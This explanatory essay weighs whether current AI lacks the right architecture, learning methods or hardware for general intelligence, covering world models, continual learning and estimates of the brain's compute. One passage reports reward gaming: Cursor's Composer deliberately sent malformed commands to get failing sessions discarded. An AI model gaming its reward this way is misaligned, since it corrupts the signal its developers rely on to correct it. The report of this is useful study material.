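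Meta presented V-JEPA 2 in June 2025, while LeCun still worked there. Its researchers trained the encoder on more than a million hours of internet video. They then trained a new predictor on about 62 hours of robot-arm recordings, with the arm's movements as $z$. To do a task, the system encodes a photograph of the goal and tries many possible sequences of movements in the predictor. It picks the sequence whose predicted result is closest to the goal, makes only the first movement, and repeats the process from a new camera image.

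In two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, the system picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of attempts, and did the same with a box in 65%. Octo, a robot model trained to imitate demonstrations, succeeded in 15% and 10%. But the system needed photographs of the intermediate stages as well as the goal, and its performance depended on the camera's position. These are simple tasks by the standards of 2026. LeCun has since founded a company, AMI Labs, to develop world models.

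Errors also compound in JEPA. When the predictor forecasts ten movements ahead, each prediction builds on the one before, as each token does in a language model. V-JEPA 2 limits this by taking a new observation after every movement and correcting its predictions. A language model can similarly correct itself by reading an error message and trying again.

GPT-6 Astra's success at controlling robots is the strongest reason to doubt that a system needs this design. LeCun's side can reply that Astra did poorly when movements had to be precise, where a model of physical detail should help most. So text and images seem to give a model a usable but coarse picture of the physical world.

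### Networks joined to programs

Other critics want to combine neural networks with explicit rules or programs. Marcus has argued for this since his book *The Algebraic Mind*. A rule such as "$x + 0 = x$" applies to every number, but a network that learns from examples may apply it correctly only to numbers like those it has seen. Marcus therefore wants systems that contain symbols and variables as well as learned patterns.

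Chollet proposes program search, in which a system solves a new problem by building short programs from reusable pieces and testing them against the examples. The number of possible programs makes this difficult. With 100 basic operations, there are $100^{10}$, or $10^{20}$, programs of ten steps. If a neural network can narrow each step to five promising operations, much as intuition might, about ten million programs remain, and a computer can quickly check each one exactly.

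AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, works similarly. A person provides a first program and a scoring procedure. A language model writes changes to the program, a computer runs and scores the results, and the best versions go into a database that the system uses in the next round. One task was to multiply two four-by-four tables of complex numbers with as few multiplications as possible. The school method takes 64, a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49, and AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48.

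AlphaEvolve is limited to problems that a computer can score, and it is little evidence against transformers, because a transformer writes the suggestions. The same is true of the models in Koplow and colleagues' experiment. A language model that writes and runs code is already a hybrid of learned patterns and exact rules, without any change to the network. Marcus can fairly say that this vindicates the idea of a hybrid, though it doesn't show that the symbols have to be inside the network.

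### What each design predicts about transfer

The proposals lead to different expectations about how skill should carry over from one field to another:

| Design | What should carry over | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent layers mixed with a transformer's | Nothing in particular, but every field should need less data | A plain transformer that learns as much from the same data |
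| JEPA world model | Knowledge of how things move, from video to new robots and places | A model without such training that needs no more robot practice |
| Network with program search | Pieces of program, from one problem to the next | A system that gets no faster after solving related problems |

Only the first prediction has had a large and fairly controlled test, in *Olmo Hybrid*, and the results supported it. V-JEPA 2 transferred what it learned from video to robot control, but it differed from Octo in both training data and architecture, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of architecture. Astra's robot results might count against the second prediction, but its training may have included robot material.

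The evidence for program search is mostly about exactness. AlphaEvolve has worked on problems in several fields, but it starts each one from a program and a scoring procedure that people supply. It is therefore general in the way AlphaZero was, as a method people can apply repeatedly. A better test would be to give the system a long series of related problems, let it keep the pieces of program it had written, and measure whether later problems took less search than they would have from scratch.

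## Is the limit in how the systems learn?

A transformer could have an adequate design and still learn badly. Language models need far more text than a child does, and they usually stop learning once their makers release them. Both problems concern the training, so developers might be able to fix them without replacing the network. Mark Girolami, a Cambridge professor, leans this way. According to Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026), he sees models' failure to keep learning as mainly a matter of how people design and deploy AI systems, and not necessarily a limit of the architecture. (He has also co-founded a company that sells a remedy.)

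### Words and tokens

Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimated how much language people take in. Someone who hears little speech and doesn't read may meet only 30 million words by the age of 20, while a keen reader from a talkative home may meet 400 million. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, makes a similar estimate in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. He assumes 2,000 words an hour, which gives about 200 million by adulthood. Companies rarely publish the size of their training sets, but he puts those of leading models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Dividing the tokens by the words gives these ratios:

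| Words by about age 20 | Model trained on 10 trillion tokens | Model trained on 100 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 330,000 | 3.3 million |
| 200 million | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| 400 million | 25,000 | 250,000 |

Tokens are a little shorter than words on average, so the true ratios are slightly lower. In 2023 Frank estimated the gap at a thousandfold to a hundred-thousandfold. The gap has since grown because training sets have become larger.

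These figures leave out everything a child sees and touches. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this sensory data, counted as tokens, plausibly matches or exceeds a leading model's training data. Patel puts it at only tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. There is no agreed way to convert sensory experience into tokens, so it's hard to say which estimate is closer. But Patel and the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes both point out that people born blind grow up about as intelligent as anyone else, so the volume of sensory data probably isn't the main explanation.

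The way children get their data may matter more. Frank notes that children get much of their language from conversations they take part in, often with adults who simplify their speech. A child can ask about a word they don't know. Pretraining uses text that people have already written, which doesn't change in response to the model's mistakes.

### Does evolution count as training?

Another reply is that evolution pretrained humans, so it's unfair to compare a baby with a network that starts from random weights. People do bring a lot of knowledge to a new task. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes a 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues, who altered a simple video game so that ladders, monsters and other objects no longer looked like themselves. People took over 20 minutes to finish the altered game, compared with under two for the original.

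The experiment doesn't separate what the players inherited from what they learned in childhood. Patel argues that they can't have inherited much directly, because the genome is too small. It has about 3 billion base pairs, each able to store two bits, so it holds at most about 0.75 gigabytes. (Patel uses 3 gigabytes, but this doesn't affect the argument.) The weights of a leading model take up terabytes. Evolution therefore can't have set the strength of every connection in the brain. It more likely determined how the brain learns and what it finds rewarding, such as food, company and novelty.

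So evolution should count as prior training under Chollet's definition, which allows for whatever a system started with. But if evolution mainly produced a better way of learning, developers still have to find one. Patel adds that evolution might explain the trillions of tokens in pretraining but not the data that models need afterwards. Developers pay hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes for a single office skill, whereas an educated person can learn another programming language without a hundred teachers.

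Perhaps the models are just too small, since bigger networks learn more from each token. A formula from a 2022 study of a model called Chinchilla gives an idea of how much size could help:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^\alpha} + \frac{B}{D^\beta}$$

$L$ is the model's prediction error, $N$ the number of weights and $D$ the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that the researchers fitted to their experiments. If a developer has split a fixed compute budget between size and data in the best way, the first fraction is $\beta/\alpha$ times the second. An infinitely large network would remove the first fraction, so the second could grow by a factor of $1 + \beta/\alpha$ before the error was back where it started. The developer would then need less data by a factor of

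$$\left(1 + \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With the study's values of 0.34 for $\alpha$ and 0.28 for $\beta$, this comes to about 8.5, which Patel rounds to ten. Even the smallest ratio in the table, 25,000, would only fall to about 2,900. The formula comes from models much smaller than today's, so applying it to infinitely large ones is risky, but it suggests that size alone won't close the gap.

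Developers can also make up for scarce data with extra computation. Training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as training once on four times as much text. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* also points to EfficientZero V2, a 2024 system that plans using a learned model of the game and reuses its old experience. It beat the human baseline on average across a set of Atari games after about two hours of play on each. Byrnes replies that a person can't attend to much that's new while replaying old games, so he thinks it's misleading to leave this kind of practice out of a comparison with people.

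Byrnes also raises a harder objection, that no existing general method could spend the equivalent of 18 years on videos, books and virtual worlds and then learn to drive a real car in 30 hours. The post's author replied that there was a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. But two years of driving is about 17,500 hours, nearly 600 times as long as Byrnes's 30, so the author concedes much of his point.

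### Is a slowly learned skill a lesser skill?

Chen and colleagues, who argue that current models already have general intelligence, accept that the models learn from far more data than children do. They reply that a chess master who took ten years to become one is just as good as one who took a year. Elisa Freschi, who quoted the passage on Daily Nous, answered that the difference in data is too large for this comparison. She thinks the simplest explanation is that a baby recognises a pattern, while a language model learns through the sheer quantity of data. Wellesley College's *AI Learning Efficiency* goes further and argues that a system that could not learn would, by definition, have only narrow intelligence.

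The comparison is right about chess, but the master who took one year would probably also learn the next game faster. So the reply works only if generality means doing many tasks rather than learning them.

But models learn quickly from their prompts. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* notes that a leading model often learns a new notation from a single example. Julian Togelius found that people learn unfamiliar video games far faster than any AI model, according to NYU Tandon's *Humans Can Still Beat AI at Video Games*. That is no longer true of all such games, since GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median human tester on most levels of ARC-AGI-3. Learning that changes a model's weights is slow, and it is the only kind that lasts beyond the prompt.

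Patel himself doubts that slow learning matters for common jobs. A company can train a model once on every public program on GitHub and spread the cost over billions of sessions, whereas a person who had to read that much code to become a competent programmer would be unemployable. Slow learning is more of a problem for work that is unusual or specific to one employer, because nobody has collected the data beforehand.

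### Why the weights stop changing

When a user corrects a chatbot, its weights stay the same. The provider may store the correction in a database and add it to later prompts, which Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares to the notes of the amnesiac hero of the film *Memento*. Companies do update their models, but the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* explains that they do so in separate phases of collecting feedback, training a new version, testing it and releasing it.

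Providers have several reasons not to let conversations change a model's weights. If every conversation did, malicious users could teach the model to be racist. Keeping separate weights for each user would also be expensive, because providers save money by running many users' requests through the same weights at once. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) points out that safety reviews, benchmark reports and outside approvals all refer to a particular set of weights, so they no longer apply once the weights change.

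The oldest reason is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new destroys what a network had learned before. It can happen in a network with only two weights, whose output is

$$y = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$$

Suppose both weights are 0.5. The network already gets fact A right, that the inputs (1, 1) should give 1. A developer then trains it on fact B, that the inputs (1, 0) should also give 1. The network's output for B is 0.5, and only the first weight affects that output, so training raises the first weight to 1. The network now gets fact B right, but the inputs (1, 1) give 1.5, so it no longer gets fact A right.

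The model could have stored both facts, because weights of 1 and 0 give the right answer for each. Training on B alone didn't lower the second weight because the model could learn B without that change. If the developer alternates between the two facts, the error on A halves with each round and the weights approach 1 and 0.

Developers do something similar by mixing old data with the new. They also use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. Transformer reports that this works for small updates but can't handle larger changes in skill. A bigger network may not help either, since *CLaaS* (2026) cites evidence that larger language models forget more.

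Forgetting can be partial. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), researchers taught small models twenty facts one after another and tested whether the models could still use the earlier ones. Sometimes a model had stopped using a fact in its answers, but the increase in the fact's probability from training remained. Some knowledge that seems erased may therefore still be stored in the model, which no longer accesses it.

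### The case for learning on the job

In a June 2025 essay, Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem". Transformer reports that he argued it was a major obstacle to general intelligence and that nobody would solve it within a few years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, later agreed with him. People in most jobs become useful by learning about their colleagues, their customers and their own mistakes. Tech.eu describes companies that have to guide a model repeatedly, as if it were always a new employee.

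The same article cites a 2026 McKinsey survey of 1,719 executives. Eighty per cent said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% said it had contributed to their organisation's earnings. The systems' lack of continual learning might explain some of that difference, but so might slow adoption or executives overestimating their own productivity.

In *The Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue more broadly that AI agents should have one long stream of experience instead of many short conversations. They want agents to act in their surroundings as well as talk, and to get rewards from the results of their actions, not from a person's opinion of them. A health assistant, for example, might get its reward when a user's sleep improves over several months. They also want agents to be free to reason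 in ways that people don't. VentureBeat's *The era of experience will unleash self-learning AI agents across the web* quotes their prediction that experience will "ultimately dwarf the scale of human data used in today's systems".

Silver and Sutton believe that today's technology is a good enough foundation if developers choose the right algorithms, so they too think the limit is mainly in how systems learn. Developers have already adopted part of what Silver and Sutton propose. A model that tries thousands of proofs and gets a reward for the valid ones is learning from experience, but it does so before release, on problems that people chose for it.

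### Notes instead of new weights

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thinks continual learning is a distraction. According to Transformer, he expects that scaling up existing systems will produce something indistinguishable from human learning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the weaker claim that models could transform society without continual learning.

A model can keep a lot in its prompt. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares 128,000 tokens to a 300-page book, and some models now accept a million or more. At Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour, an employee takes in about 16,000 words in an eight-hour day, so a million tokens would hold roughly three months of work. When the prompt fills up, the harness can summarise it or retrieve only the relevant notes from a database. On ARC-AGI-3, better memory in the harness was enough to raise Astra's score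 to nearly perfect.

The post also gives reasons why this may not be enough. Finding the right note among millions of tokens is difficult. Learning from a prompt probably recombines ideas that a model already has, whereas changing the weights might let it form new ones. Notes can hold a list of passwords, but some office skills may be more like playing the violin, which nobody learns just by reading advice.

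*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares the two approaches directly. It tests eight methods on the same small model, Qwen3-8B, with three unrelated subjects in a row: using software tools, answering questions about finance, and biology. Two of the methods left the weights alone and improved a written prompt or a set of notes. One of these, GEPA, raised the finance score by almost 40% while it was working on finance, but nearly all of that gain disappeared when it moved on to biology. Forgetting can evidently happen without any change to the weights, because a prompt rewritten for biology may no longer suit finance.

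The steadiest of the eight methods, SDFT, changed all the weights but also trained the model to stay close to the answers its previous version would have given. It was the only one to finish with all three scores at or above their starting levels, but the same constraint made it slow to replace outdated facts. In tests on facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia, reinforcement learning adapted best, although unreliable rewards easily disrupted it.

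Notes did better on chains of tasks in which a model's own earlier actions changed the situation. Both notes and ordinary fine-tuning beat the untrained model at every chain length. But the researchers concluded that prompts and notes alone were insufficient in most of their settings. The model was small, however, and answered without written reasoning. Larger models may well make better use of notes, so the result doesn't refute Lambert.

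### Changing the weights during use

Test-time training adjusts a model's weights on the problem in front of it. Given a puzzle with three worked examples, a program can hide one of the answers and train the model to produce it from the other two examples. It repeats this for each example, often with rotated or recoloured copies, and then asks the model the real question. This brief retraining raised scores on ARC-AGI-1 in 2024, but the program usually discards the changes afterwards, so the model is no better prepared for the next puzzle. TTT-E2E applies the idea to long texts by updating weights as the model reads, and S&P Global (2026) thought it might be a more viable path to continual learning. In similar work on robots, Ying Wang, LeCun and colleagues have developed a world model that adapts while planning, for example when an object turns out to be lighter than expected (NYU Center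 for Data Science, *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training*, 2026).

SEAL, a method that researchers at MIT presented in 2025, has a language model write its own training data. The model reads a passage and writes notes on it, such as facts that follow from the text. A program fine-tunes a copy of the model on these notes, then asks the copy about the passage without showing it the text. The model is rewarded for notes that lead to good answers, so it gets better at writing useful ones. Copies fine-tuned on SEAL's notes answered 47.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 33.5% for copies fine-tuned on the passage alone. But the model tended to forget earlier passages as it took in new ones.

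Google's researchers changed the network as well. Their Titans design, from the end of 2024, adds a small memory network whose weights keep changing during use. The system turns each piece of text into a key, which works like a label, and a value, which is the content to store. The memory network tries to produce the value from the key, and its error determines how much its weights change. Leaving out a term for momentum, the rule is

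$$M_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,M_{\text{old}} - \theta\, \nabla \lVert M_{\text{old}}(k) - v \rVert^2$$

where $M$ stands for the memory's weights, $k$ and $v$ are the key and the value, $\theta$ is the step size and $\alpha$ is the share of the old memory that fades. Suppose the memory is a single number that starts at 0, the value to store is 10, $\theta$ is 0.25 and nothing fades. The gradient is −20, so the number rises to 5. If the same value comes up again, it rises by only 2.5, because the value is now less surprising.

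Nested learning, published by the same group in November 2025, extends this to most of the network. A transformer has only two speeds of learning. Its attention layers respond to every token but keep nothing once the text is gone, and its weights never change after training. Google's test model, Hope, has a chain of blocks that learn at different speeds. Each block collects corrections over a stretch of text and applies them at the end. Blocks that update after short stretches pick up new material quickly, while those that update after long stretches preserve older material.

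*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* reports that, after fine-tuning, Hope stayed above 90% accuracy on a test that required combining facts scattered through 10 million tokens. It also describes an experiment in which models had to learn two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other from their prompts. An ordinary model lost the first language when it moved on to the second. A version that learned at three speeds did nearly as well as if it had learned only one language. Ordinary transformers were still better at recalling details from short texts.

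These models are small, and the largest Hope model trained from scratch has 1.3 billion weights. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that nested learning was not a breakthrough and probably just makes a model "forget a little bit less". He thinks a system that learned as people do would have to collect its own data from new experiences and work out what problem it was trying to solve, and Google's tests covered neither. Hope's way of learning also depends on a different architecture, so the results don't show that the transformer was adequate.

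### A released model that keeps learning

The clearest case of a model that goes on learning after release comes from Cursor, which makes a program for writing software. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company retrains its Composer model on users' reactions. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from real sessions, turns signs of approval or annoyance into rewards, and adjusts all the model's weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if it hasn't become worse. The whole process takes about five hours. In its account of an earlier system, Cursor notes that most providers release a new model every few months.

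The gains were small. In a trial with users, the rate at which Composer's edits stayed in their code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Composer also learned unwanted behaviours. At first the company discarded any session in which the model sent a badly formed command, so Composer learned to avoid a bad reward by deliberately sending one when it was likely to fail. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by counting such commands as failures.

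Composer learns continually but inefficiently, needing billions of tokens to improve slightly. Every user also gets the same weights, so it can't learn one company's habits the way a new employee does. Composer's developer says it is exploring versions for particular organisations.

In 2025 Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that someone would solve continual learning "in a satisfying way" in 2026. On 2 December 2026 Tech.eu reported that the reasoning models that companies use still didn't learn continuously. One way to test a future claim to have solved continual learning would be to let a model work at a company for a month, delete its notes, and see how much of the job it could still do.

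## Do computers have as much processing power as a brain?

In the 1970s, two researchers at Stanford University disagreed about what AI was missing. John McCarthy, who had named the field, thought existing computers were fast enough but researchers lacked the right ideas. His student Hans Moravec, who was trying to make computers see, thought the machines were far too slow. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that McCarthy jokingly put the shortage of ideas at two Newtons and three Einsteins.

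In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976) used the eye to estimate how much slower computers were than the brain. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and the eye handles about ten images a second. He assumed that the brain performs a thousand simple operations on each image, such as detecting edges, which makes 10,000 operations a second. Stanford's PDP-10 computer would have needed 160 seconds for each operation, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. Moravec then reduced his estimate to 100,000 times too slow, because a program needn't apply every operation to every part of a picture.

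McCarthy (1976) replied within weeks in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*. At 160 seconds per operation, a thousand operations take less than two days, and McCarthy pointed out that Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. If brute force could solve vision, Moravec could have demonstrated it slowly on a single image. McCarthy doubted that the ideas of the time would be enough even with a billion times the processing power, though he conceded that the shortest path to AI might well include Moravec's millionfold increase.

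This is a good objection to the claim that somebody already had the program and only needed faster hardware to run it. But Moravec also argued that fast computers help people find the program, by letting them try competing methods and see which ones work. It is hard to do much trial and error when each image takes two days.

Later history supports Moravec on the practical route, since today's models depend on enormous amounts of computation. But McCarthy (2007), in *WHAT IS ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE?*, still thought that the computers of 30 years earlier had been fast enough. He also wrote that when a computer needs a lot of computation to match people, its designers don't understand how to do the task efficiently, so on his view a huge training run is a sign of missing ideas.

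Moravec's hardware forecasts turned out to be quite accurate. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimated that imitating the retina takes a million edge or motion detections, ten times a second, at 100 computer instructions each, or $10^9$ instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that the whole brain would take $10^{14}$ instructions a second, and expected cheap machines to reach this in the 2020s. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card released in 2022, performs about $8.3 \times 10^{13}$ FLOP/s, though an instruction and a FLOP are not quite the same thing. There was still no human-level AI when the card came out.

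### Counting the brain's operations

Moravec's estimate for the brain had risen from $10^{12}$ operations a second in the 1970s to $10^{13}$ in the 1980s and $10^{14}$ in the 1990s. The last increase came from scaling up the retina by volume instead of by number of neurons. The most thorough later attempt is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any cognitive task a brain can do, given the right software. The brain is only one system that does these tasks, so a better design might need far less processing power.

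He gave most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method, which adds up the work of the brain's parts. Neurons send one another electrical pulses, or spikes, which pass through connections called synapses. A model that reproduced this signalling could leave out most of the chemistry inside each cell. The main calculation is

$$\text{FLOP/s} = \text{synapses} \times \text{spikes per second} \times \text{FLOP per spike at a synapse}$$

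The brain has roughly $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ synapses, and Carlsmith thinks an average neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second. He allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each spike's effect on a receiving neuron. Multiplying these figures gives a range of $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ FLOP/s. Computing whether each neuron fires adds an amount in the same range, assuming $10^{11}$ neurons and between 100 and a million FLOP/s for each.

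Learning and other kinds of signalling add to the computation required. Carlsmith's best guess is that they don't raise the total much, since many of the processes are slow or imprecise, but he is unsure about learning. The total depends on which details of the brain a model can omit. Simulating the brain's molecules would need about $4 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP/s, by one estimate he cites. Neuroscientists can't yet determine by measurement which details can be omitted, because they can't reliably record how a neuron turns its inputs into outputs in a living, behaving animal.

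Carlsmith also considered three other methods. The functional method takes a part of the brain that computers can already imitate and scales up. The communication method starts from how fast the brain moves information around. The limit method uses a law of physics, Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information. The brain runs on about 20 watts, which limits how many ordinary FLOP an ideal computer could do on the same power. Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, his own summary, gives these results:

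| Method | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|
| Mechanistic | $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ |
| Functional, from Moravec's retina estimate | $10^{12}$ to $10^{15}$ |
| Functional, from neural networks that imitate the retina | $10^{16}$ to $10^{20}$ |
| Functional, from image recognition (high-end assumptions) | $3 \times 10^{16}$ to $3 \times 10^{17}$ |
| Communication (one example) | $10^{16}$ to $3 \times 10^{17}$ |
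| Limit | At most about $7 \times 10^{21}$ |

The two retina rows differ by a factor of at least ten and at most 100 million. Moravec assumed that the retina only detects edges and motion, but it also anticipates movement and adapts to changes in light. The neural networks reproduce more of this behaviour, but may use more computation than necessary. Carlsmith concluded that $10^{15}$ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that a computer would need more than $10^{21}$. He warns that the people he interviewed may have leaned towards low figures.

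### A lifetime of thought and a training run

A billion seconds is about 32 years. At Carlsmith's middle figure, a brain performs

$$10^{15}\ \text{FLOP/s} \times 10^9\ \text{s} = 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

in that time. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, also manages about $10^{15}$ FLOP/s at the low precision used for AI, so one of them at full speed could do the same arithmetic in the same 32 years. There are a great many of them. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported the worldwide total in January. Counted purely in arithmetic, that is 15 million brains at the middle estimate, or 150,000 at $10^{17}$ FLOP/s per brain.

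Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. The table compares this with a billion seconds of brain activity.

| Brain's speed (FLOP/s) | FLOP in a billion seconds | Brain lifetimes in Grok 4's training |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{13}$ | $10^{22}$ | 50,000 |
| $10^{15}$ | $10^{24}$ | 500 |
| $10^{17}$ | $10^{26}$ | 5 |
| $10^{21}$ | $10^{30}$ | 0.0005 |

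Some very strong models used less. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports that Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models used no more than $10^{26}$ FLOP, including reinforcement learning, and that many used considerably less. At the middle estimate, that is at most 100 lifetimes. A commenter noted that because the disclosure covers only "most" models, the company's strongest ones may have used more.

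Even if the brain's processing power is at the top of Carlsmith's central range, the largest known training run used more arithmetic than a person's brain does in 32 years. Yet language models still learn less from each example than people do. If the range is about right, a shortage of arithmetic in training can't be the whole reason. Some better way of learning would then run on machines that companies already own, so by the test in the first section, the shortfall is one of software. Larger machines might also fix it without a better way of learning.

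This conclusion may not hold if the brain does much more than $10^{17}$ FLOP/s, as the last row allows, if evolution counts as part of a person's training, or if FLOP is the wrong thing to count.

### Could a mind run on a gaming card?

Steven Byrnes, who doubted that existing methods could learn to drive as quickly as a person does, is much more optimistic about hardware. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he gave a 75% chance that a single gaming PC with an RTX 4090 could run an AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed. He assumed that people already knew how to build such an AI and had spent a few years making it efficient.

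Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's formula but prefers the low figures: about $10^{14}$ synapses, closer to 0.1 spikes a second than to 1, and one FLOP per spike. He then argues that simulating neurons is an inefficient way to do what they do. A laptop can multiply two numbers far faster directly than by simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator that is multiplying them. Similarly, the Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990, ran at 3 megahertz, but a programmer who wanted to imitate it perfectly struggled to reach full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC, which is a thousand times faster. Imperfect imitations that played the same games had run well on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. Byrnes suggests that doing the brain's work without copying its neurons might reduce the computation needed by perhaps a factor of 100, though he admits that he gives no justification for the number.

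David Dalrymple, one of the experts Carlsmith interviewed, thought Byrnes's estimate was about a thousand times too low. He assumed that each synapse has about ten changing quantities that need updating 100 times a second, mostly for learning and memory. That is 1,000 operations per synapse per second, or $10^{17}$ for the whole brain. Slow chemical changes can affect what a person remembers the next day, even if they don't affect the next thought.

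Another objection is that a graphics card reaches its advertised speed only when it multiplies full tables of numbers. In the brain, most neighbouring neurons have no direct connection, and few fire at any moment. One reader of Byrnes's post calculated that a card using full tables would have to store the missing connections as zeros, giving about $10^{15}$ connections, and update them all 100 times a second, which takes $10^{17}$ FLOP/s. A program could skip the zeros, but it would then have to fetch about $10^{14}$ bytes a second from memory. An RTX 4090 can fetch only about $10^{12}$, so by this estimate the job needs about 100 cards.

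Carlsmith accepts that FLOP/s is often not what limits a brain model. He mentions Eugene Izhikevich, who couldn't store the 10,000 terabytes of connection strengths in his brain simulation and had to regenerate its anatomy at every time step. FLOP/s can also mislead about ordinary AI, since new hardware can speed up models by much more than its FLOP/s suggests, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) note in *The Epoch Brief*.

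Byrnes replies that a program needn't store every synapse, because the brain holds far less information than its number of synapses suggests. He guesses that a tenth of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, stores the sort of knowledge a language model has, and that this knowledge would compress to about $10^{10}$ bits. The whole cortex would hold about 10 gigabytes, which the card could read 100 times a second. In 2024 he raised the limit to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who was said to have memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. That much would not fit in the card's 24 gigabytes of memory. Byrnes still kept his odds the same, partly because people don't seem to search their whole memory for each thought.

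The objection is probably right about copying a brain, and Byrnes may be right about a redesigned program, but nobody has written such a program to test. The disagreement matters a lot for whether a mind could run on a home computer, but less for whether the hardware exists, since a hundred GPUs (graphics chips) would be a small purchase for an AI company. *brain efficiency much more than you wanted to know*, another LessWrong post, gives a less extreme estimate than Byrnes, that about 1,000 GPUs could run 1,000 copies of one brain-sized network. It concludes, much as McCarthy did, that we lack knowledge of the brain's algorithms.

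### Running a mind and finding one

Carlsmith and Byrnes mainly estimated the computation needed to run a finished system. Training one takes far more. Carlsmith's example is an image classifier, ResNet-152, that uses about $10^{10}$ FLOP to label a picture but needed about $10^{19}$ to train, a billion times as much. By contrast, Byrnes points out that raising a child to be a 20-year-old engineer takes only about 20 times as much brain activity as a year of the engineer's work, while one estimate of the same ratio for AI is several hundred million.

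Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, used his figures in 2020 to forecast when developers could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She compared the cost with several quantities from biology, which she called anchors. The lowest was the $10^{24}$ FLOP of a human lifetime. The highest was about $10^{41}$, her estimate of all the computation in animals' nervous systems over the course of evolution. Most of her weight went on anchors in between, which assumed a network that does roughly as much work per second as a brain but learns by current methods. In simplified form, their cost is

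$$C = F \times H \times D$$

where $F$ is the FLOP for one second of the network's thinking, $D$ is the number of lessons it needs, and $H$ is how many seconds it must think before it finds out whether it did well. Suppose $F$ is $10^{15}$ and the network needs $10^{13}$ lessons. If each takes a second, training costs $10^{28}$ FLOP, 20 times as much as Grok 4. If each takes a day, it costs about $10^{33}$. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, developers would reach the first figure in about two years and the second in about nine.

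Cotra's median forecast was around 2050, and in 2022 she brought it forward to about 2040. Yudkowsky had objected in 2021 that she was reusing Moravec's old method. According to *Hans Moravec*, a page on an unofficial wiki, Yudkowsky noted that Moravec had used it in 1988 to predict human-level AI by 2010. By Moravec's own account, though, his 1980s forecast was that a $10,000 computer would have brain-scale power in about 2020 or 2030. Yudkowsky's main complaint was that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that the amount one needs is hardly evidence of the amount the other needs.

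His complaint has some force because the range is so wide. Grok 4's training compute exceeded the lifetime anchor by a factor of 500 and fell short of the evolution anchor by a factor of $2 \times 10^{14}$. The method therefore can't determine a date without further assumptions about how well the software learns. But Cotra at least stated those assumptions, whereas forecasts based only on brain-equivalent hardware left them out. Developers also don't need to repeat evolution's search, which was undirected and mostly involved animals far less intelligent than humans.

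### Is human-like learning out of reach of any computer?

Iris van Rooij and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, argue that no hardware will be enough. They imagine an engineer who can collect as many examples as she likes of how people respond to situations. She has to find a program, within a length limit, whose responses are human-like at least slightly more often than chance. They set out to prove that no method can do this in a reasonable time as the situations get larger.

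The proof turns another problem into the problem of learning human-like behaviour. The other problem starts with a set of questions and answers for which either a short program gets every answer right or no short program beats chance. Telling these two cases apart is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that computer scientists believe have none. Anyone with a fast way of learning human-like behaviour could tell the cases apart by applying it to the questions and checking whether the resulting program beat chance. So if computer scientists are right, there is no fast way of learning human-like behaviour.

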